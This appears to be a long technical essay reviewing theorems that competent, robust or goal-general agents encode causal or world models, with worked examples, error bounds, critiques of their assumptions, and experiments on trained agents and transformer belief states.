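*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the assumption that the agent's decision does not affect its environment. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, works through an example in which the decision influences a variable *B*, *B* may influence *A*, and the agent scores 1 if its decision matches *A*. Forcing *B* to 0 stops the decision from influencing *A*, so the agent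 can only guess *A*'s value. If an added intervention sets *A* to 1 with some probability, the agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 when that probability reaches 2/7, which implies that *A* had a 70 percent chance of being 0 without the added intervention. Repeating the test with *B* forced to 1 gives a 10 percent chance that *A* is 0, so *B* influences *A*.

The workshop version replaces the old restriction with some demanding assumptions. The agent must be optimal, and the observer must already know the decision's direct effects. In the example, the procedure can't discover how *B* responds to the decision, so the observer has to supply that information, even though we would expect an agent's world model to include the effects of its own actions.

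The procedure also requires that no single decision is best for every fixed value of the other variables in the scoring rule. This condition fails in the first example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper, where a sprinkler system earns points when the grass is wet and loses some for running. Whether the grass is wet or dry, the system scores more with the sprinkler off, and the only reason to turn it on is to wet the grass. Many ordinary tasks are like this, because actions have drawbacks and are worth taking only for their effects.

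Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the method to repeated decisions in which the state is partly hidden. They treat two successive time steps as a single network, in which the earlier decision follows a fixed policy. If the environment works the same way at every step, the arrows and probabilities they recover apply to all steps.

### Changes that models meet in training

Pretraining a language model satisfies the original restriction, because predicting the next piece of a text doesn't alter the text. Texts also describe many changes. For example, a medical report may list the drug a patient received before describing what happened next, and a model has to take the drug into account to predict the rest well. But the theorem requires low regret after every change, whereas the training loss is an average over a vast number of passages, so a model can respond badly to rare changes with almost no increase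 in loss.

Engineers who train image classifiers often shift the images or add noise, and both count as mixtures of local interventions. But the correct label usually stays the same, so there is no switching point to find. A network can do well by learning to ignore such changes, without learning what causes what.

Training robots in simulators that vary friction and mass at random is a closer match, because the best action often depends on these quantities. But the robot usually has to infer friction and mass from how it moves, its actions affect its surroundings, and only a few variables change. Reinforcement learning for language models tends to vary the goal more than the environment, and Richens and colleagues assume varied goals when they recover transition probabilities.

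We can therefore expect trained models to have causal information about changes that were common in training and altered the best response. Ordinary training includes nothing like the complete set of interventions that the theorem requires.

### Tests on trained models

Recent tests suggest that many models are far from robust enough for the theorem to apply. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing learned world models, found that even mild changes to the environment made most models' plans succeed far less often. A model's predictive accuracy was also a poor guide to whether its plans would work.

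In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what causal knowledge remains in a system after training. They prove that if two environments look identical in training but differ in, say, the delay before an action takes effect, no method can reliably recover the right delay from the trained system, which is the same problem as with the hospital records.

They also trained classifiers to identify causal mechanisms from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. Accuracy, averaged over the possible answers, fell from 95.8 percent for the original mechanisms to 58.3 percent after the delays changed. Either the classifiers or the language model could have caused the drop, but it shows that decoding mechanisms successfully in one setting is weak evidence of a causal model that carries over to another.

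In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used TD-MPC2, a publicly available world model for controlling simulated robots. After some actuators' effects were reversed, the model predicted the direction of an actuator's effect correctly only 5.7 percent of the time, which suggests that it was still applying the old mechanism. Data from five states per actuator raised the figure to 94.8 percent without harming predictions about the unchanged actuators. These results are consistent with the theorem, which applies only to agents that already do well after such changes.

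Other studies link causal training to robustness. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that stronger interventions in the training data improved both the recovery of causal mechanisms and accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) added a component with an explicit causal graph to several world models and reported better generalization. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for language-model agents, some of which receive the true causal structure. These experiments are mainly relevant to the converse theorem, because they show that causal structure can help an agent adapt. They don't show whether an agent could adapt equally well without it.

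A more direct test would find the switching points of a trained agent that copes with a wide range of announced changes, infer a causal graph from them, and compare it with the true one. *ACED-Bench* (2026) has suitable environments. A program builds each causal model and calculates the correct answers, while the language model is given only a scientific story, descriptions of the variables and the results of its own investigations. A tester could state *q* in the prompt and raise it until the model's choice switched.

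## Agents that can pursue many goals

A year after Richens and Everitt studied a fixed task across varying environments, Richens and colleagues fixed the environment and varied the goal instead. They proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, an outsider can work out from the agent's choices alone how the environment responds to its actions.

Here the observer infers the environment from a policy and its goals. The inferred environment includes the effects of the agent's own actions, which the observer in Ceriscioli and Mohan's procedure had to know already. By comparison, planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from an environment and a policy.

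### Goals made of sub-goals

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The probability of moving to each possible next state is fixed and depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an accurate estimate of these transition probabilities. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions, never chooses at random, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

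A sub-goal requires the agent to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal is a choice between two sequences of three sub-goals, so its depth is three.

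Suppose the agent's failure rate, its regret as a fraction of the best possible chance of success, is at most δ for every goal up to depth *n*. The theorem states that for a transition with true probability *p*, the agent's policy then determines an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success still determines *p* to within 0.032 if it maintains that fraction up to depth 5,001.

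The guarantee is weak for rare events. If *p* is 0.001, the error bound at depth 501 is 0.0021, about twice *p*. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that such an agent has any information about whether a one-in-a-thousand accident can happen. Reducing the error bound to a tenth of *p* would require goals of depth about 222,000.

### A bet on the number of successes

Suppose a robot faces a sticky drawer that opens on 30 percent of pulls. After each success, the robot can push the drawer shut and pull again. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then open the drawer on at most *k* of its next ten pulls, or turn right and then open it on more than *k* of them.

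The robot has no deadline, so it can always complete its ten pulls, and it can't affect how many succeed. Its first turn is therefore a bet on the number of successes.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal robot turns right when *k* is 0, 1 or 2 and left when *k* is 3 or more. An observer who sees it switch at 3 can estimate *p* as 3/10 and infer that *p* is between about 0.26 and 0.355. With 100 pulls and a switch at 30, *p* would have to be between 0.296 and 0.306.

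A robot with some regret may bet on the less likely side, but only if that side has at least 1 − δ times the chance of the other. With δ = 0.1, the robot in the table must still switch at 3, because 38 percent is less than 0.9 times 62 percent, and 35 percent is less than 0.9 times 65 percent. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

In general, the side the robot chooses must have a chance of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 47 percent when δ is 0.1. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a random number is to land far from its average, then implies that the switching point is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the expected number of successes. For *N* pulls, the standard deviation is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing this maximum distance by *N* gives the theorem's bound on the error in *p*, because *N* pulls make a goal of depth 2*N* + 1.

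The observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. Each combination needs only one goal per value of *k*, so the agent has to be competent only at these goals, not at every goal of the same depth.

As in Richens and Everitt's proof, the observer varies a known quantity until the agent's choice switches, but here that quantity is a number of successes rather than the probability of an intervention.

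### Goals that reveal little

Goals for the next step don't give us a known number to vary. Suppose a robot has a red button and a green button, and we ask it to have a lamp on at the next step. If it presses red, we learn that red is at least as likely as green to light the lamp. But both buttons might always work, or neither might ever work, so the probability that red lights the lamp could be anything from 0 to 1. Asking for the lamp to be off only gives us the same comparison.

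Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general, and conclude that agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. Such an agent still has to know which action is best for each target, but not how likely the action is to work. Adding a single bet makes that likelihood matter. If the robot must turn left or right to bet on whether the next press of the red button will light the lamp, its choice shows whether the probability of the lamp lighting is above one half.

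An optimal policy for a single long-term goal also contains little information about the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), Harwood, Faustino and Altair show that it contains *n* log₂ *m* bits, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. A deterministic policy picks one of *m* actions in each of *n* states, so there are *m*^*n* possible policies. If each is equally likely to be optimal, learning which one is gives log₂(*m*^*n*) = *n* log₂ *m* bits.

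With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides 46 bits of information, or about a fortieth of a bit for each of the environment's 1,900 independent transition probabilities. An agent can be perfect at one task even though its policy leaves nearly everything about the environment undetermined, which is why the theorem needs many goals.

Even a complete table of transition probabilities omits causal relationships within a time step, which agents in the 2024 theorem must know. If a machine's overheating and its alarm nearly always start in the same time step, the table doesn't show which causes the other. An agent can plan for any goal involving the machine without knowing this, unless someone interferes, for instance by cutting the alarm's wires.

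Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Even an AI system that handles every request in a familiar setting may therefore have no information about what happens when something in that setting breaks.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

An agent that picks its first move by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of winning the bet, and its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. So if agents can randomize, a failure rate of one half is compatible with complete ignorance. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that when the failure rate is below one half, an observer can still estimate the transition probabilities by finding the value of *k* at which the agent's more likely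 first move changes. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than before. For *p* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 250 tries, the error is at most 0.046 instead of 0.033.

Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in. The theorem then covers even a robot with no sensors, because the goals still refer to the true state of the drawer and there is still no deadline. A blind robot that pushes and pulls at random will eventually complete its ten pulls, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out. It only has to choose the correct first turn, which depends on *p*.

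This extension exposes a weakness in the original theorem, which is that the goals in its proof test whether an agent can compare two probabilities, not whether it can find its way around. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without any information about the environment. A penalty for taking too long, Cifuentes adds, might also make the theorem false.

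The original goals are also very long when written out as sequences. "At most 3 successes in 10" covers 176 orders of success and failure, and for 100 tries the two sides of the bet cover more than 10^30. Cifuentes replaces these goals with a choice between two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. For example, the robot can turn left and then open the drawer once, or turn right and then fail to open it *s* times in a row. The chance of one success is 30 percent, while the chances of one, two, three and four failures in a row are 70, 49, 34 and 24 percent. An optimal robot therefore switches from right to left at four failures, which puts *p* between 0.276 and 0.318.

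Longer runs give better estimates, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound. But long runs almost never happen. With this drawer, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about one in three quadrillion. Because the failure rate is a fraction of the best possible chance of success, the theorem requires the agent to choose well even between two bets this unlikely to succeed. No training process could enforce this, since neither bet would ever succeed during training.

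### Models of part of the world

Real agents are usually better at some things than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no agent that falls short of optimal can have a fixed failure rate for every goal, because shortfalls compound. An agent with 99 percent of the best possible chance of completing a task has less than half the best possible chance of completing it 69 times in a row.

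Their formal result covers only deterministic agents that choose an action from the current state and the goal, with no memory of what they have already done. Such an agent can't press a red button and then a green one from the same position, so it fails completely at some goals of depth two. The impossibility result therefore doesn't extend to agents with memory, which Richens and colleagues consider. But small errors build up over long tasks in practice, which is a good reason to study agents whose competence is local.

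Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They offer the agent a choice between exactly *r* and exactly *r* + 1 successes. If its failure rate on these goals is at most δ, which must be below one half, then after *N* tries the error is at most

1/(2(*N* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2δ)

This bound is much tighter when δ is small. For *p* = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and 100 tries, it is 0.008, compared with 0.050 from the original formula. But the second term doesn't shrink with more tries, because neighbouring numbers of successes become almost equally likely and an agent with a little regret can confuse them. For δ = 0.1 and 1,000 tries, the new bound is 0.032, which is looser than the original bound of 0.017.

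The method certifies a transition if the true probability falls within the range that the agent's choices imply. To run this check, we must already know the true probability, from a simulator or from measurements. A certificate can therefore confirm that an agent's behaviour fits what we already know about the world, but we can't use it to learn anything new about the world.

Lu and colleagues tested an agent in a maze with 625 states. The agent planned its routes from a map that the researchers had built from its random exploration. The researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent took the key to the door by nearly the best route, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. The experiment shows that the certificate can be used to identify the accurate parts of a map. It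 doesn't show that competence leads agents to form maps, because the researchers built this one.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) restricts the theorem to actions that reliably do what the agent intends, such as grasping a block with nothing on top of it. It also allows the agent to fail badly at a small share of its tasks. It proves that the agent's policy still very probably determines the results of the reliable actions, with a typical error that shrinks like 1/√*n*. The proof assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful because an agent that is wrong about one transition will tend to fail every task that depends on it.

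They also tested partial models in planning. A language model predicted the results of a simulated robot arm's actions on a table of blocks. When the search considered every action, it found no rewarding arrangement of three blocks within its budget of four simulations, but when a language model first listed the possible actions, the search needed only 2.75 simulations on average. This is evidence that partial models are useful, but the researchers didn't extract a model from a competent agent's choices, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

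### Extracting models from agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. At every depth tested, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them.

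The procedure still worked well. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, where it leveled off. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155. The remaining error probably comes from mistakes in what the agents had learned, which deeper goals can't remove.

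However, each agent worked by estimating the transition probabilities from its exploration and planning with them, so it contained an explicit world model by design. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from the agent's choices alone, but it leaves open whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire the same information.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, provide better evidence on that point. They study agents that learn Q-values. For each goal *g*, the Q-value of action *a* in state *s* is the total reward the agent expects after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. Exact Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

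Q(*s*, *a*, *g*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × ( *r*(*s*′, *g*) + γV(*s*′, *g*) )

Here *r* is the reward for reaching the next state *s*′, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Normally the agent learns Q from experience in the environment. Letcher and colleagues treat Q as known and solve for the transition probabilities P.

Each goal gives one equation for the probabilities of where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to room A, B or C, and for one goal these rooms are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. If the action's Q-value is 0.5, the action might always lead to B, or it might lead to A and C equally often. A second goal, for which the rooms are worth 0, 1 and 0, distinguishes the two cases, because the Q-value is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

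The main theorem for finite environments is that, for almost all reward functions, the Q-values for as many goals as there are states determine every transition probability. If each action has only one possible result, a single goal is enough for almost all reward functions. The exceptions include some natural cases, such as a maze with a reward only at the exit. All rooms the same distance from the exit have the same value, so you can't tell from the Q-values which of them an action leads to.

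These goals are much more realistic than bets on hundreds of successes, and training often uses similar rewards. But the observer needs the agent's Q-values, not just its choices, and many agents, including most language models, don't compute them.

Letcher and colleagues extract a model in practice with a method they call P-learning, which starts with a guess and adjusts it until it fits the Bellman equation. In one test, they trained agents to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to any of four positions, without giving the agents an explicit model of the arm. The learned Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. This may be because training makes the Q-values of successive states consistent with each other before it makes them correct, and P-learning depends on that consistency.

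The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal for goals unlike any in the original training, such as making the joints turn at a particular speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed in a valley to climb out. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four goals about position and another on four goals about speed. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other, in squared error, than to the true dynamics. This suggests that agents trained on very different goals can learn the same information, although a flaw in the extraction method could also make both models wrong in the same way.

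These results are good evidence that ordinary training can produce agents with detailed information about their environment, even with far fewer goals than the theorems for continuous environments require. But Letcher and colleagues used a separate planning algorithm to reach the new goals. The original Reacher agent could not pursue a target speed, although its Q-values contained the information needed to do so.

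### What "contain" means

The proof in *General agents contain world models*, by Richens and colleagues, shows only that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities. The paper was first titled *General agents need world models*, which suggests that the agent relies on a model to act. "Contain" is closer to the proof, but it still suggests an object that someone could find inside the agent.

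In their discussion of limitations, Richens and colleagues write that the theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that it doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. The drawer robot could satisfy the theorem with a stored rule to turn right when *k* is below 3 and left otherwise, much as the delivery robot relied on its table of doors.

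The conclusion is therefore informational, and strong for its kind. Conant and Ashby's "model" could be a constant policy that contains no information about its environment, whereas this theorem recovers probabilities that an outsider can use to predict what will happen. These are the true probabilities, not just beliefs that would make sense of the agent's behaviour. If we assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

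A model of the environment extracted from an agent's choices is guaranteed to be accurate only if the agent is competent. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, we can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. Anyone who extracts a model without checking how well the agent performs may therefore get a false one.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and see this as a reason to build agents with explicit world models. The first claim is right if it means these agents must acquire the information somehow. But the theorem holds however they acquire it, and the Reacher agents did so through model-free training. Explicit models may still be better for other reasons, such as being easier to inspect.

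They also suggest that safety researchers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. This would be very valuable where the agent understands its surroundings better than its supervisors do. But the procedure estimates one transition at a time, and an environment described by 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10^30 states. The estimates are also least accurate for rare transitions, which include many of the accidents that a safety check most needs to predict.

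### Whether current systems meet the condition

The theorem's agents most closely resemble reinforcement learning systems that accept goals in temporal logic, the formal language Richens and colleagues use. They cite several such systems but leave extracting models from them to future work. Even their own agents, which planned with explicit models in environments of only 20 states, exceeded every useful limit on the failure rate for some goals.

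Training also puts little pressure on an agent to meet the condition at great depth. A goal with 250 tries takes at least 500 steps. If training discounts rewards by 1 percent per step, success at the end of such a goal is worth less than 1 percent of an immediate reward, so an agent loses very little by betting badly.

Language-model agents can work on much longer tasks and accept these goals in ordinary words. If we told one that a drawer opens on 30 percent of pulls, it could easily calculate which way to bet, but the probability would come from our instructions. To meet the condition in an unfamiliar environment, the agent would have to know the probability before its first move, because that move is the bet. A capable agent that explores a new website before deciding what to do would therefore fail. It may bet well after exploring, but the information could then be in the record of its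 exploration instead of its weights.

The condition is far easier to meet when the result of an action is certain, as it is for most software commands. When *p* is 0 or 1, the bound on the error is zero for any failure rate below 1. If we already know that a command either always works or never does, a single bet is enough to find out which. Current language models could probably win such bets for thousands of common commands. The theorem's conclusion very likely holds for those parts of their environment, but we could learn the same thing by asking the model what each command does.

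## Average performance when the state is hidden

The theorem about many goals does not apply to an agent that fails completely on even one of them, and Richens and colleagues found such failures in every agent they trained. Nayebi replaces the limit on each goal with a limit on the average regret over a set of tasks. When the state is hidden, these tasks concern only what the agent will observe, whereas Cifuentes's goals refer to the true state.

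### From regret to wrong bets

All of Nayebi's results start from a bet with two sides, exactly one of which will win. Suppose the better side wins with probability ½ + *m*, where *m* is the margin. If the agent picks the wrong side with probability *w*, its chance of success is

V = (1 − *w*)(½ + *m*) + *w*(½ − *m*) = ½ + *m* − 2*mw*

The best possible chance is ½ + *m*, so the regret is

δ = 2*mw* / (½ + *m*) = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

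The multiplier grows with the margin, because a wrong bet costs more when the odds are lopsided. If the margin is at least γ, the multiplier is at least c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), and therefore

*w* ≤ δ / c(γ)

For example, if the better side wins at least 75 percent of the time, γ is 0.25 and c(γ) is 2/3. An agent with regret 0.05 then picks the wrong side with probability at most 0.075. If the better side wins only 51 percent of the time, the same regret allows any choice.

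The inequality also holds on average, but it constrains only the bets with clear margins. If half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.25 and the average regret over all bets is 0.05, the agent picks the wrong side in at most 15 percent of the bets in that half.

Nayebi claims in the abstract that low average regret "forces world models". The paper defines a predictive world model as anything inside the agent that is enough to determine or approximate the probabilities of future observations. The inequality proves only that an agent that scores well on clear bets seldom picks the wrong side. An agent that looked up its bets in a table would also satisfy the inequality.

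### How low the average has to be

For agents that can see the state, Nayebi uses the same bets as Richens and colleagues, on whether an action will succeed at most *k* times in *n* tries or more often. The observer adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more" over all values of *k*, makes a small correction, and divides by *n*. The average error in the estimated transition probabilities is then at most

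2*t* × (average of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)) + δ/c(γ) + terms of order 1/*n*

where δ is the average regret and *t* = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). With enough tries, only δ/c(γ) remains. For γ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.075.

An error bound of 0.075 is loose because most transition probabilities are small. The probabilities of all the states an action might lead to add up to 1, so in an environment with 20 states they average 1/20. A model that assigns zero to every transition therefore has an average error of 0.05, which is already below the bound.

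An agent can have an average regret of 0.05 in a 20-state environment while its choices reveal nothing about the environment, so even a sharper proof could not guarantee an accurate model at that regret. One such agent always bets on "at most *k*", whatever the action and the value of *k*. The observer's procedure extracts exactly the all-zero model from it. The agent bets wrongly only when *k* is below the typical number of successes, which is true for about a fraction *p* of the possible values of *k*. With many tries, its average regret is therefore about the average of *p*, which is 0.05.

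With γ = 0.25, beating the all-zero model requires an average regret below 0.033 even with unlimited tries, and below about 0.024 with 1,000 tries and five equally likely results for each action. Guaranteeing an error of 0.005, a tenth of the all-zero model's, requires a regret below 0.0033. These limits shrink as the number of states grows. With 1,000 states, beating the all-zero model requires a regret below 0.0007. No test could confirm a regret low enough for an environment with 10^30 states.

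The problem comes from averaging over every conceivable transition, nearly all of which are very unlikely. Nayebi's proof bounds the error for each transition before averaging, so a tester can pick one transition that matters. If its true probability is 0.5 and the agent's average regret over the bets on 1,000 tries is 0.05, the error is at most about 0.13. This bound is useful because the all-zero model would be off by 0.5.

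### Histories that need different memories

When the state is hidden, the agent has to rely on its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Each of Nayebi's tests specifies a series of actions and a set of possible observations. The agent bets on whether the actions will produce one of those observations.

Suppose a household robot faces a closed cupboard. Earlier, it saw someone either put a kettle in or take it out, and someone may have moved it again since. If the robot opens the door, it has a 90 percent chance of seeing the kettle in the case where the person put it in, and a 10 percent chance in the case where the person took it out. The closed door looks the same in both cases.

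If both histories leave the robot with the same memory, it must bet on the kettle with the same probability *q* after either one. Its chance of betting wrongly is 1 − *q* after one history and *q* after the other, which averages ½ for any *q*. It therefore succeeds half the time on average when it could have succeeded 90 percent of the time, so its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

In general, treating two such histories alike costs an average regret of at least c(γ)/2. Suppose we randomly draw pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and a test for each pair. Let *a* be the chance that the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ, but the agent's memory is the same after both histories. The memory theorem states that

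average regret ≥ *a* × c(γ)/2

With γ = 0.25 and a regret of 0.05, *a* is at most 0.15.

This quantifies one half of Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem, that different posteriors require different memories. Nayebi's theorem doesn't require the agent to act optimally or have the smallest possible memory. But it is informative only if the tests often call for opposite bets. If only one draw in ten does, *a* can't exceed 0.10 even for an agent with no memory, so an upper limit of 0.15 on *a* rules nothing out.

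The theorem also requires the agent to distinguish two histories only when the difference reverses a confident bet. If the kettle is 90 percent likely after one history and 60 percent likely after another, the best bet is the same, so the agent's memory can be the same after both unless some other test separates them. As with the Gooder Regulator theorem, the agent may store a distinction in any form.

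### Probabilities and counterfactuals

Even optimal bets may not reveal how likely anything is. Nayebi proves this with two environments that differ only in a probability *r*. In each, the agent sees an endless run of zeros with probability *r* and an endless run of ones otherwise. For example, *r* might be 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. Zeros are more likely in both, so the best bet is that a test will succeed if zeros would pass it and fail otherwise. An optimal agent therefore makes the same bets in both environments, and an observer can't tell from the bets which one it is in.

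To recover the probability, the tester has to compare the event with lotteries whose odds are known. The agent can bet on the event or take a lottery that wins with probability λ. As in Richens and Everitt's proof, the point at which an optimal agent switches reveals the probability. For an imperfect agent, the observer averages its probability of choosing the event over *K* evenly spaced values of λ. The mean squared error of this estimate is at most

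2δ + 1/(4*K*²)

With perfect choices and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05. With a regret of 0.05, the bound is about 0.32, no matter how many lotteries there are. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing 50 percent every time gives a typical error of 0.29, slightly below that bound. To guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1, the regret must be below 0.005.

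The observer can sometimes also recover how the agent's situation evolves if regret is low enough. This requires a fixed list of tests whose probabilities change linearly after each action and observation. Nayebi expects this to be realistic in restricted settings that a tester can reset, such as an agent that repeats the same short workflow.

Knowing every transition probability exactly is still not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a machine has a lamp, a green button and a red button, and tosses a hidden coin each time someone presses either button. In one version, the lamp lights on heads whichever button was pressed. In the other, green lights the lamp on heads and red lights it on tails. Both buttons light the lamp half the time in both versions, so no bet on what a button will do can distinguish the versions. But if you press green and the lamp lights, the coin landed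 heads, so pressing red on the same toss would also have lit the lamp in the first version but not in the second.

This problem disappears when every action has only one possible result, because the transition probabilities then determine what each alternative would have done. Otherwise, an observer can't tell from the agent's competence alone whether a different action would have prevented a particular accident.

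### Regimes and agreement between agents

Nayebi derives several further results from the memory theorem, including one about modularity and one about environments that switch between regimes. Suppose a museum locks a side door at night, and a robot in a windowless corridor must bet on whether the door will open. The corridor looks the same at noon and at midnight, but the right bet is different. If the robot's average regret is low, its memory must usually distinguish day from night when the difference reverses a confident bet.

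Nayebi compares variables that track regimes to emotions, which persist for a while and influence many decisions, but makes no claim about whether agents feel anything. The proof assumes that two histories lead to opposite confident bets only if they come from different regimes, and then applies the memory theorem. This supports less than the comparison suggests, because the robot could satisfy the result with a note about one door that affects none of its other decisions.

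A more ambitious corollary says that two capable agents must end up with equivalent memories. For each history, list the tests that call for a confident "yes", those that call for a confident "no", and those too close to call. Nayebi makes three assumptions:

- Both agents' regret can be brought as close to zero as we like.
- Whenever two histories have different lists, some test in use calls for opposite confident bets.
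- Each agent's memory is minimal, meaning that histories with the same list always leave the same memory.

The list determines the memory by minimality. The memory also determines the list by the memory theorem, because an agent that gave the same memory state to two histories with different lists would incur some regret. Each agent's memory therefore divides up histories exactly as the lists do, so each memory state of one agent corresponds to exactly one memory state of the other.

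Half of this conclusion comes from the minimality assumption. Ordinary training doesn't enforce minimality, so two equally good networks may keep different useless details. The assumption about tests is also demanding. Suppose one history makes an event 90 percent likely and another makes it 60 percent likely. The two histories have different lists when γ is 0.25, but that event doesn't call for opposite bets, so a different test has to separate them.

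Nayebi connects the corollary to evidence that different networks represent things in similar ways, as do networks and brains. But a dictionary can pair memory states arbitrarily, so finding that a simple linear function translates one network's activity into another's would show much more agreement than the corollary implies.

### Belief states in transformers

The memory theorem implies little about a transformer working on a single text, because the text can serve as its memory. Experiments are needed to determine whether the network also computes a summary of what it has read.

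The natural candidate is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. Researchers study belief states with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The current belief is a list of probabilities, η, and the matrix *T*ₓ holds the chance of emitting symbol *x* while moving from each state to each possible next state. After seeing *x*, the new belief is η*T*ₓ, scaled to add up to 1.

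One simple process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever. Someone who starts watching at a random moment may see either of these pairs:

| Symbols seen | What comes next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random bit | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 50% | 75% |

The two pairs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different belief states, so a network that kept only that prediction would lose the difference between the belief states.

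In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such processes. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. The researchers found a linear function that turned the 64 numbers in the network's final layer into points forming nearly the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed towards the middle of the triangle.

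However, the next-symbol probabilities in that process already determine the belief. A better test used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit showing whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The distinctions between beliefs that give the same next prediction were spread over several layers and had partly disappeared by the last one, which only has to produce that prediction.

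*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect a linear pattern. The probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief state, so a network that stores the belief state can compute any of these probabilities with a single linear map. This makes belief states convenient but doesn't prove that a network must use them.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested each of six open language models on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models had not been trained on these processes. After enough letters, they predicted well, and linear functions recovered the correct beliefs from their internal activity with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

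The researchers also changed the models' activity at the last ten positions, replacing the part that encoded the belief with the pattern for a different belief. The models' predictions moved to what the new belief implied, especially when the change was in the final third of the layers. Inserting a random belief instead didn't produce the target prediction. This kind of test, which Li and colleagues recommend, is evidence that the models use the encoded belief.

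But the evidence is weaker for the parts of a belief that affect only later predictions. A belief includes the next-symbol probabilities, so intervening on it may affect the output only by changing those. Balcells and colleagues found signs of the rest of the belief in later layers after an intervention, but couldn't establish that it affected predictions further ahead. The models' output was also typically only as accurate as that of a predictor using the last four or so symbols, although their internal activity contained better predictions.

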